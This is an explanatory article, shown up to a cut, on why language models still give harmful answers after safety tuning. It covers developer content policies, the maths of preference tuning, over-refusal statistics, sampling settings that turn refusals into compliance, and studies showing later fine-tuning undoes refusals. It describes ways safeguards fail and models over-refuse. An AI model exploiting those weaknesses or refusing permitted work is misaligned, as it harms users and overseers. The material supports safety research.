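# Harmful output from language models as a tuning problem

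## How a model is tuned, and what developers mean by a tuning problem

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. Such a model first learns from a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, which includes abuse, instructions for crimes and encouragement to suicide. A model that learns to predict this text can also produce text like it.

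Developers call the later rounds of training fine-tuning, or simply tuning, and use them partly to make harmful answers rare. When a released model still gives a harmful answer, its developer tends to treat the answer as a sign of incomplete tuning and tune the model further. This diagnosis can be right for some failures but not others. Judging it requires some idea of what counts as harmful and how many other stages shape an answer.

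### What counts as harmful content

Typical examples of harmful content are a list of suicide methods (encouragement of self-harm), the steps for building a bomb (practical help with violence), new taunts for a bully to use on a gay schoolmate (harassment), and a story about a pupil having sex with a teacher (sexual content involving minors). All four examples appear in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition of the company's document on how its models should behave.

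A written policy has to define where each kind of harmful output begins, which is harder than naming the kinds. Sexual content involving minors is the only kind that OpenAI prohibits in every circumstance, though the model may discuss abuse in non-graphic, educational terms. Detailed weapons instructions are "restricted": the model must not supply them for any purpose, including research, but it may translate or summarize text the user provides. Erotica and gore are "sensitive", and the model may produce them in a suitable medical, historical or artistic context. For harassment, the limit depends on the target. The model must not produce demeaning content about a race, a religion or a sexual orientation, even if a user asks for it, but it should roast a short, balding professor who requests it.

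Under the same policy, the model's response should also depend on the user's stated intent. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should give the formula and the result, 4π/3 cubic metres, but it should refuse if the user says they want the figure in order to buy enough explosives. Although any geometry textbook contains the answer, OpenAI reasons that helping someone who has announced such a purpose would endorse it.

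Other developers draw the lines in different places, and all of them revise those lines. One archived version of Anthropic's usage policy barred users from encouraging or engaging in self-harm, and from generating any content meant for sexual gratification. Another version barred facilitating or concealing self-harm, and counted disordered eating and compulsive exercise as forms of it. A usage policy binds the people who use a model, whereas the Model Spec describes the model's own answers, so their rules do not correspond exactly. When Anthropic revised its policy in June 2024, it cited the practical uses of its models, changing laws, and the growing capability of both the models and its tools for detecting misuse. A later revision (Anthropic, 2025) added a section on breaking into computers and networks, after a year in which models had become much better at acting on their own.

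OpenAI's policy has also changed. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals. In October 2026 it reorganized the whole document around five values, including harm minimization (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the red-line principles, which cover the gravest harms, had not changed. An answer that breaks one developer's policy may satisfy another's, so a count of harmful answers means little until the reader knows which policy the counters applied.

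### One request through the stages

An example from OpenAI's Model Spec shows what each stage of development can do. A user writes that they have lost their job and cannot pay the rent, and asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI wants the model to express concern, tell the user that they are not alone, and point to a crisis line. The reply it marks as a violation is also sympathetic, but names hardware stores and online retailers. That information is not dangerous by itself, but giving it here is harmful because the user may be considering suicide.

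In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict text from the large collection. This produces a base model, which has no particular role in a conversation. Given the message about the rope, a base model continues it, perhaps with more of the same complaint, a stranger's kind or cruel reply, or the name of a shop. Pretraining determines what the model knows and what sorts of text it can write. A developer can change this by choosing the data. OpenAI, for example, filters child sexual abuse material out of its collection. Filtering would do little for the rope request, since no developer would remove the fact that hardware stores sell rope.

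In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model on example conversations that contain the answers it wants. For plainly harmful requests the example answer may be a refusal, and for the rope message it would be the concerned reply. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant and gives it default ways of responding. The examples are finite, so the model has to generalize from them to messages they don't cover.

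In preference tuning, people or another AI model compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the language model further to make high-scoring answers more likely while keeping it close to where it started. The concerned reply becomes more likely if the judges prefer it to the shopping advice, but judges who favor direct answers may choose the shopping advice instead. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to shape how Claude responds to people who mention suicide or self-harm.

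The system prompt is text that the developer places ahead of the conversation. It doesn't change the model itself, and the developer can rewrite it without any training. Anthropic's system prompt for its own chat service includes guidance on sensitive conversations. OpenAI can use a system prompt to tell the model that a user is a teenager, and companies that build products on its models can add their own instructions. OpenAI ranks these instructions. Its "root" rules, including the rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm, take priority over anything written by a user, a customer company or in a system prompt. The model follows this ranking only as far as training has taught it to, so this stage also depends on tuning.

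The safety classifier comes last. It is a separate model that checks the conversation as it happens and can block an answer or send the conversation elsewhere. It can also influence the answer indirectly. When a classifier at Anthropic detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's prompt mid-conversation. The rope message is difficult for a classifier for the same reason it is difficult for the model. The warning sign is the combination of a lost job, unpaid rent and rope, and a check for forbidden words would find none.

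### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (October 2025), a short overview, describes four steps: pre-training, post-training, pre-deployment evaluations and post-deployment. Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning both belong to post-training, where OpenAI says the model "leverages learned patterns to provide helpful answers". The evaluations test the model's capabilities and safety, and include red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. After release, the company monitors use and acts on what it finds.

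Many of the protections the overview describes for people in distress belong to the last step. A router detects signs of acute distress and sends those parts of a conversation to a different model. OpenAI gives a more protected version of ChatGPT to users it identifies as under 18 and to users whose age it cannot estimate with confidence. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert when automated systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. A user who sends the rope message might therefore get a different model, different rules and a human reviewer, depending on their age and what the classifiers detect.

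OpenAI's overview is good evidence of how the company assigns responsibility, but it gives no figures for how much harmful output each step prevents, so it doesn't show how well the assignment works. The company has since organized its account differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows a model through research, internal deployment and external deployment, with containment in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research. In both accounts, tuning is one of several layers.

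### Permissive output and over-refusal

A model can fail to follow its policy in two ways. Permissive output is an answer that includes content the developer's policy tells the model to withhold, such as directions to a hardware store. Over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. OpenAI lists many cases of over-refusal as violations, including refusing to give the volume of a bomb to a user who has shown no wish to build one, and refusing to translate a question about whether cannabis is legal. Asking the first user whether they intend to build the bomb is also a violation.

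A model can refuse a request without saying so. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how the answers used in safety tuning cause false refusals, asked human raters to label answers to harmless requests that look harmful. Raters were told to count an answer as a refusal if it withheld the information, or if it dwelt on risks and gave off-target advice. By that standard, the reply OpenAI wants for the rope message would be an over-refusal if a climber got it after asking an ordinary question about rope.

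The two errors are linked because harmful and harmless requests resemble each other. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the link to the training examples. When a developer pairs harmful requests with refusals, the model learns cues that predict a refusal, including innocent words and phrasings that happened to appear in the harmful requests. Those cues then trigger refusals wherever they occur. For example, a model trained on many suicidal messages about rope might offer a crisis line to a sailor who asks about rope.

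Suppose that tuning in effect gives each request a danger score *s*, and that the assistant declines whenever *s* reaches a threshold *t*. The rate of permissive output is then P(*s* < *t* | harmful), the share of harmful requests that fall below the threshold, and the rate of over-refusal is P(*s* ≥ *t* | harmless). Where the scores of the two groups overlap, lowering *t* reduces permissive output and increases over-refusal. Because harmless requests are usually far more common, even a small rate of over-refusal can mean many refusals. For example, if 10,000 people ask about rope and 10 of them are at risk, a model might miss five of the 10. A round of tuning that catches those five, but also treats one percent of everyone else as suicidal, would produce about 100 new over-refusals.

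Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on the harm. Many people would accept it for questions about suicide but might not for questions about the history of explosives. Tuning can also reduce both errors if it gets better at separating harmful requests from innocent ones instead of moving the threshold. The method proposed in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* achieved a better balance than earlier ones by taking the innocent cues into account during training. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) considers over-refusal and harmful compliance together because stronger safety tuning can also lead to more over-refusal, so measuring only one error can make a model look better than it is.

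Some requests are hard to classify as safe or harmful, however good the training. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The question could come from a pupil, a display organizer or someone making explosives. OpenAI now trains its models to give as much help as is safe in such cases, instead of choosing between a full answer and none. It calls this approach safe completion.

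### The tuning diagnosis and its rivals

The tuning diagnosis comes down to three claims:

1. Pretraining supplies the ability to produce harmful content.
2. Tuning sets the willingness to produce it. "Willingness" here is shorthand for a probability: how often the model supplies the content when a request invites it.
3. More or better tuning can therefore correct a permissive answer.

Each of the three claims can be false for a separate reason. The ability may come from the conversation rather than from pretraining, as when a user pastes in the dangerous text. Tuning may set the probability in ordinary conversations but not in long or unusual ones. The third claim does not follow from the first two, though it is presented as their conclusion. Even if tuning controls how readily a model answers, a developer might be unable to change its response to one kind of request without also changing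 its responses to others, or to change it for every wording of the request.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) comes closest to a developer's own statement of the diagnosis. It gives four reasons why the company's models do not yet fully follow its policy. Training may lag behind the latest version of the policy, or it may accidentally teach the wrong behavior, which OpenAI treats as "a serious bug". Training also cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. Finally, a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. All four reasons attribute the shortfall to training, but they do not support the third claim equally. Another round of tuning could plausibly fix a lag or a wrong lesson. The gaps in coverage and the unintended reasons are limits on tuning itself, so one would expect some residual permissiveness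 (permissive output that remains after safety tuning) however many rounds a developer adds.

OpenAI also leaves room for other explanations. When behavior and policy disagree, it may change the policy instead of the model, and it points out that the policy describes the model and leaves out much of the product around it. Five rival diagnoses follow from the stages above:

- The training data may be at fault, if the developer left in material that the model never needed.
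- The policy may be at fault, if it permits the answer or fails to foresee the case.
- The system prompt may be at fault, if its instructions push a well-tuned model toward the harmful answer.
- The product's design may be at fault, if features such as memory, or missing age checks and alerts, turn a tolerable answer into a dangerous one.
- The user's misuse may be at fault, if someone puts an innocuous answer to a harmful purpose that the model could not have detected.

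OpenAI handles some spam and scams mainly through monitoring and enforcement, because it thinks the violation lies in what people do with the text afterwards.

A single bad answer is rarely enough to diagnose the fault. If a chatbot tells an unemployed user where to buy rope, the cause may be too few examples of indirect distress in the tuning data, a customer company's prompt that tells the model to act as a cheerful shop assistant, or a router that failed to pass the conversation on. Developers can test these explanations by changing one stage, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the answer changes. A successful fix doesn't prove where the fault lay, because extra tuning can sometimes compensate for a fault that began elsewhere.

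## Theory: why tuning makes harmful answers rarer but does not remove them

If harmful output is a tuning problem, further training should make a harmful answer less likely. For preference tuning, researchers can work out how much less likely, because the standard training objective has an exact solution. In that solution, every answer the model could give before tuning keeps some probability afterwards. How much probability a harmful answer keeps depends on how much higher the reward model scores the safe answer, and on how far the developer lets the model move from its starting point.

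### From comparisons to scores

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain how preference tuning turns judges' recorded choices between two answers into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer *y* to a request *x* has a hidden score, or reward, r(x,y), and that the chance of a judge choosing y₁ over y₂ is

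P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If their rewards differ by 0.5, the one with the higher reward wins about 62% of comparisons, and if they differ by 4, it wins about 98%.

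The reward model is a neural network that learns these scores from the recorded choices. If y_w is the answer the judge chose (the winner) and y_l the one the judge rejected (the loser), training minimizes the loss

L = −E[log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))]

where E means the average over the recorded comparisons. A pair that the network ranks correctly with a gap of 4 adds about 0.02 to the loss before averaging. A pair that it ranks wrongly by the same gap adds about 4.

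The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a request leaves the loss unchanged. The reward model therefore learns which of two answers is better, but has no fixed score at which an answer becomes acceptable.

### The objective and its optimum

Training the language model for high scores alone would be risky. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and the language model might settle on a handful of high-scoring replies. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

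maximize E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x))

In this formula π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to request *x*, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, which supervised fine-tuning produced. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers the model in training gives, and it is zero only if the two models behave identically. The positive number β sets how heavily divergence is penalized, so a smaller β means stronger tuning.

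The solution takes a few lines of algebra, which Rafailov and colleagues give in full. For a single request, the objective is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), this equals the average of

log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum over all possible answers, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), makes it one:

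π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimize is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Training cannot affect Z(x), which depends only on the starting model and the rewards. The quantity is therefore smallest when the divergence is zero, meaning π equals π*.

In the best possible tuned model, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a belief update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula does not depend on where the reward comes from, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it both to human preferences and to rewards from automatic checks of correctness.

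This kind of tuning multiplies an answer's starting probability by a positive number, so it cannot reduce a positive probability to zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it also cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Language models give every possible next piece of text at least a minute chance, so no answer has a starting probability of zero before any sampling rules apply.

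### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to remove the separate reward model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two language models:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) directly, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same request, and the Z(x) term is the same in both, so it cancels:

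P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(β log[π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

The probability of a human choice now depends only on the tuned model and the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces π* with the model being trained and minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded comparisons. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the steps are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly.

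If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and the comparisons are plentiful and varied enough, DPO has the same optimum as reward-model training. It is also simpler to run, which makes it convenient for research. One study used it to examine what changes inside a model during training against toxic text.

### What remains of a harmful answer

Dividing the optimum's probability for a harmful answer by its probability for a safe one makes Z(x) cancel again:

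π*(harmful) / π*(safe) = [π_ref(harmful) / π_ref(safe)] · exp(−Δ/β)

Tuning multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gap, r(safe) − r(harmful). This factor shrinks quickly as the gap grows but never reaches zero. *BSO* (2026), a study of safety tuning, derives a version of this ratio with an extra penalty for unsafe answers. It also rewrites part of the factor as the judges' odds of preferring one answer over the other, raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.5, tuning squares those odds, so a preference of about 55 to 1 becomes a factor of about 3,000.

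Suppose the starting model answers some kind of request harmfully with probability 0.20, so the odds of a harmful answer are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Suppose also that all its safe answers have the same reward and all its harmful answers have the same lower reward. If the two rewards differ by 4 and β = 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds by exp(−8), about 0.00034, and the model still gives a harmful answer about once in 12,000 tries. If the rewards differ by 0.5, with the same β, tuning multiplies the odds by exp(−1), about 0.37, and the probability falls only to about 0.08.

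The rope message could produce a gap that small. If the judges saw few messages like it, the reward model may give almost the same score to a kind reply that lists shops and one that doesn't. Tuning of the same strength would then have far less effect on the model's reply to this message than on its reply to a request for bomb instructions.

The table gives the share of harmful answers at two strengths of tuning. In the last row, the reward model wrongly scores the harmful answer higher.

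| Reward gap Δ | Predicted preference for the safe answer | Harmful share at β = 0.5 | Harmful share at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 36 million |
| 0.5 | 62% | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 40% | 65% |

Stronger tuning helps most where the reward model already scores harmless answers well above harmful ones. It helps only modestly where the gap is small, and where the reward model scores harmful answers higher, it raises their share further above the original 20%.

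Suppose that 99% of harmful requests have a gap of 4 and 1% have a gap of 0.5. At β = 0.5, the model gives a harmful answer to about 1 in 1,080 requests, and the poorly judged 1% accounts for about nine-tenths of those answers. Stronger tuning, with β halved to 0.25, lowers the rate to about 1 in 3,060. In this example, better coverage in the training data lowers it further. If β stays at 0.5 and enough good comparisons are collected to raise the gap on the poorly judged 1% to 4, the rate falls to about 1 in 12,000.

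*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO has no performance guarantee when its fixed set of comparisons covers only some of the answers the model might give, because the trained model may then produce answers unlike any in the data. Methods that sample new answers during training stay within the range of the starting model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to cover enough possible answers for the largest models.

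Assuming that all harmful answers get the same reward also overstates how much tuning reduces them. When the rewards vary, the exponential gives most weight to the harmful answers with the highest rewards, so those that remain after tuning tend to be the ones the reward model scores too highly.

A small remaining probability matters more if some prompts can raise it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that if tuning makes a behavior rare without removing it, some prompt brings it out. The proof relies on assumptions about how a model mixes good and bad behavior, and it does not show how often ordinary users would write such a prompt.

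### Training that stops short of the optimum

The formula describes a perfectly trained model. Developers often train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which only approximates that optimum by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the model in small steps.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2026) measured the shortfall in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and requests from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. From 10,000 sampled answers per request, they estimated the highest average reward that any method could reach for a given divergence from the starting model. They then trained the model with PPO, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a method related to PPO that scores each answer against others to the same request). Even after an extensive search for good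 settings, all three fell well below the limit at every divergence tested.

A simple method called best-of-N sampling came close to the limit. It generates *N* answers and returns the one with the highest reward. At the far end of the range, however, it needed nearly 10,000 answers per request, too many for a commercial product. So the optimum is achievable in principle, but the usual training methods get lower safety scores than the formula predicts for the same amount of change.

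Rafailov and colleagues had earlier trained models to write positive film reviews in 22 runs and found that DPO gave a clearly better trade-off between reward and divergence than PPO. The two results are compatible because one method can beat another while both remain below the limit.

Training can also have the opposite of its intended effect. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes a case in which DPO, meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The DPO loss rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and this gap can widen while both probabilities fall. The lost probability then goes to other answers. In a simple example from the same study, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*,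 Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the way a single adjustment affects both the chosen and rejected answers, and derived the conditions under which their probabilities rise or fall together.

Tuning caused the fault mainly through pairs whose two answers had very similar representations inside the model. Filtering those pairs out of the data largely prevented it, which supports the view that harmful output is a tuning problem. More training on the original pairs might have made the fault worse.

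Two further studies identify reasons for the shortfall. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), most of the training signal falls on the first few words of a refusal, because the rest follows almost automatically and leaves little to correct. Training of this kind therefore mostly changes how answers begin, whereas the formula reweights whole answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) examines a shortcut in which developers estimate the divergence from samples and cap extreme values. The cap reduces noise but leaves a mismatch with the intended objective that more data will not remove.

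### Misjudged rewards

The formula also uses the rewards as they are, including any errors. If the reward model overrates a harmful answer by *e*, that answer's odds relative to a safe one rise by a factor of exp(e/β) at the optimum. An error of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7 when β is 0.5 and by about 55 when β is 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved more generally that the loss from an imperfect reward model grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/β. A developer who tunes harder therefore needs a more accurate reward model.

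They also argue that Bradley–Terry training is poorly suited to supplying one. Because it learns only which answer is better, not by how much, its errors can be very large even when the loss is as low as possible. In one of their examples, an answer that first declines and then gives malicious instructions might win every comparison with an answer that gives them outright, although both are unacceptable.

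Some developers average the scores of several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that averaging *n* models reduces independent errors at a rate of 1/√n but leaves shared errors in place. Reward models built from the same base model are likely to share some errors.

Benchmarks suggest that such errors are common. *RewardAnything* (2025) reports results from RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models judge the content of an answer instead of its style. Across nearly 40 reward models, even leading ones had accuracies as low as 46.6% when style worked against content, slightly worse than guessing between two answers. The result is from 2025 and covers a deliberately hard case, so it is weak evidence of how today's reward models handle ordinary requests. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a good benchmark score was necessary for good results from reinforcement learning but not sufficient,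 because the outcome also depended on how the reward model fitted the rest of the training setup.

### Sampling settings

The optimum gives the probability of each answer when the system samples from the model's full distribution, but many products don't sample that way. For each new token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to each candidate, and the system picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the system always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Truncation rules remove the least likely candidates.

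Decoding settings can reduce a probability to exactly zero, which tuning cannot do. If a harmful answer has to begin with a token that has a 1 in 12,000 chance, a truncation rule that drops such tokens makes the answer impossible for that request. The same rule may still allow an opening with an 8% chance. If the harmful opening is the most likely one, greedy decoding will select it every time.

To test how much the settings matter, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to each of four open models 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures from 0 to 1 and five random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices). An AI judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once. At temperature 0, the label still changed for 5% to 12%,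 which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and to the judge's own inconsistency.

The unstable requests were mostly ones where it is unclear whether the request is harmful. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, answers were unstable for 89% of the copyright requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm, while the models seem not to treat reproducing copyrighted text consistently as harm. This fits the odds formula, in which a small reward gap leaves both answers with a real chance. But 15 requests is a small sample, and Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword after the fact.

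In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested temperatures up to 2, a setting some developers use for more varied writing. Across seven open models, an average of 91.9% of the refusals given under greedy decoding remained refusals. When they drew ten answers to each refused request, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. The chance of at least one rare failure grows with each extra sample, as it does over the many conversations people have with a released product.

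Their remedy leaves the model unchanged. The system first checks whether the greedy answer starts as a refusal, and if so returns it. Otherwise it samples as usual. This raised the share of surviving refusals to 98.3%. The remedy can only preserve refusals the model would already give under greedy decoding, so it still relies on tuning to produce them.

### Elasticity: what happens when training continues

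Further training may undo even good tuning. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back toward the behavior they learned in pretraining.

Their argument starts from the fact that a program that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving likely text short codes. Training a model to predict a dataset therefore amounts to training it to compress that dataset. The researchers treat a tuned model as one compressor with limited capacity that has to compress both a huge pretraining dataset and a small tuning dataset. Each dataset influences the compressor in proportion to its size.

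They then add a little data of a third kind to represent later fine-tuning. Compression gets worse for both original datasets at rates inversely proportional to their sizes, so if the pretraining set is *k* times as large as the tuning set, compression of the tuning set worsens roughly *k* times as fast. The researchers compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end. The looser spring, which corresponds to the small tuning dataset, stretches more.

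The theory predicts two effects, which the researchers tested separately. One is "resistance", meaning that moving a model away from its pretrained behavior is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned three Llama models in stages and saved a copy after each stage. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. The second direction, back toward pretrained behavior, gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The margins were often small on the safety data, in one case 0.2320 against 0.2327. The evidence is also indirect, because the two directions use different answers, and some answers are easier to predict than others.

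"Rebound" means that the more thoroughly a model is tuned, the faster later training in the opposite direction undoes the tuning. The researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost that advantage more quickly, after which the decline leveled off. Tests with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The effect was stronger in larger models (Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models pretrained on more data (TinyLlama with 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

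The proof assumes a particular statistical shape for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. It also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. The experiments used small models, and the researchers could not afford to check the effect across the whole course of pretraining and tuning. Elasticity concerns only further training, so it can explain why an update or a customer's own fine-tuning might weaken a model's refusals, but not why a model that nobody has retrained gives a harmful answer.

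Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the pull can also be away from harm. When they trained models to misbehave and then trained them on harmless answers, the misbehavior also disappeared within a few steps. But models that had gone through more of the earlier training relearned the old behavior faster, even from checkpoints that scored the same. The pull toward pretraining does not explain this difference.

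Huang and colleagues also varied the safety data, from refusals on a single fixed template to answers in many styles. The models trained on narrower data scored lower on safety and lost that safety faster during later training, even when the later training had nothing to do with harm. They therefore advise developers to use varied safety data. Their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they say it is unclear whether it holds at industrial scale.

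## Experiments that train models on human preferences

In theory, preference tuning makes harmful answers rarer when the judges reliably prefer safe ones, and more common when they prefer harmful ones. Researchers can check this by training versions of one model on different human judgments and comparing their answers. Because the versions share the same pretraining, any difference in their answers most likely comes from the tuning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published such comparisons in 2022 and 2023, and together they found both effects.

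### The procedure

The standard procedure has six steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a base model, into an assistant called InstructGPT.

The developer first gathers prompts. OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers who had tried early versions of the assistant on a test page, with a limit of 200 per customer. Hired contractors wrote the rest. Ordinary customers seldom ask for anything dangerous, so these prompts teach a model little about dangerous requests. A developer can also pay people to red-team the model by writing prompts meant to draw out harmful output. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that Anthropic did this for its harmlessness data.

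Next, the current model answers each prompt several times. At OpenAI, this model was usually a version of GPT-3 that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts with example answers.

People then compare the answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test that checked, among other things, whether they could recognize harmful text. For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of *K* answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons. Two contractors who judged the same pair agreed about 73% of the time.

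The fourth step is to train the reward model on these pairs. OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it was used to train a language model with 175 billion, because training became unstable with a larger reward model. It predicted the choices of contractors whose data it was trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%, so it had learned something more general than the habits of a few individuals, although all the contractors came from the same small pool.

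In the fifth step, the developer tunes the language model against the reward model's scores. OpenAI did this with PPO on about 31,000 prompts. A setting called β controls the strength of the penalty for moving away from the supervised model. People rated the results best when β was between 0.01 and 0.02, and poorly when it was 0 or 2. OpenAI also mixed some pretraining text into this step, because tuning had made the model worse at standard tests of reading and translation.

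Finally, the developer tests the tuned model on prompts it has not seen. OpenAI split its prompts by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and the test. If the model does poorly on one kind of prompt, the developer can collect more prompts of that kind and repeat the procedure.

### InstructGPT and toxic text

Ouyang and colleagues found harm difficult to measure. They first asked contractors to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but stopped because the contractors had to guess how someone would use the text. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or encouraged self-harm. Such answers to customers' prompts were too rare to show a significant difference between the models.

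They therefore used RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings for a model to complete. They drew 5,000 openings, spread evenly from harmless to very toxic, and scored the completions with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. Each model completed the openings under three conditions: with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives average toxicity scores for the largest models.

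| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it scored 16% lower than GPT-3 for toxicity, and the researchers reported about 25% fewer toxic outputs. When told to be offensive, it scored 40% higher. The gap was wider in the 6-billion-parameter versions, where InstructGPT scored 0.512 and GPT-3 scored 0.261. Human ratings of completions for 1,729 of the openings confirmed the results for the first two conditions.

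Asking for respectful output hardly changed GPT-3's toxicity, and asking for abusive output changed it only a little, whereas InstructGPT followed both instructions. The supervised model was less toxic than GPT-3 in all three conditions, which suggests that InstructGPT's greater obedience to abusive instructions came from training against the reward model. However, the supervised model's low toxicity scores are less impressive given that its completions fitted the openings worst and people liked them least, possibly because many were very short or broken.

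The contractors' instructions explain much of this. During training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first, even when the user asked for something harmful. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Because the training rewarded obedience, the model became more obedient, and more training on the same judgments would probably have made it more offensive on request. The fault lay in the policy behind the judgments, which OpenAI had chosen knowingly, rather than in incomplete tuning. Ouyang and colleagues left the refusal of harmful instructions to later work because whether a text is harmful depends on its use. Toxic sentences, for example, can help to train a toxicity detector.

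### Separate data for helpfulness and harm

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) published Anthropic's version of the experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, people asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. For harmlessness, they red-teamed the model and compared its answers for harm. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a later study that reused the data, reports 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

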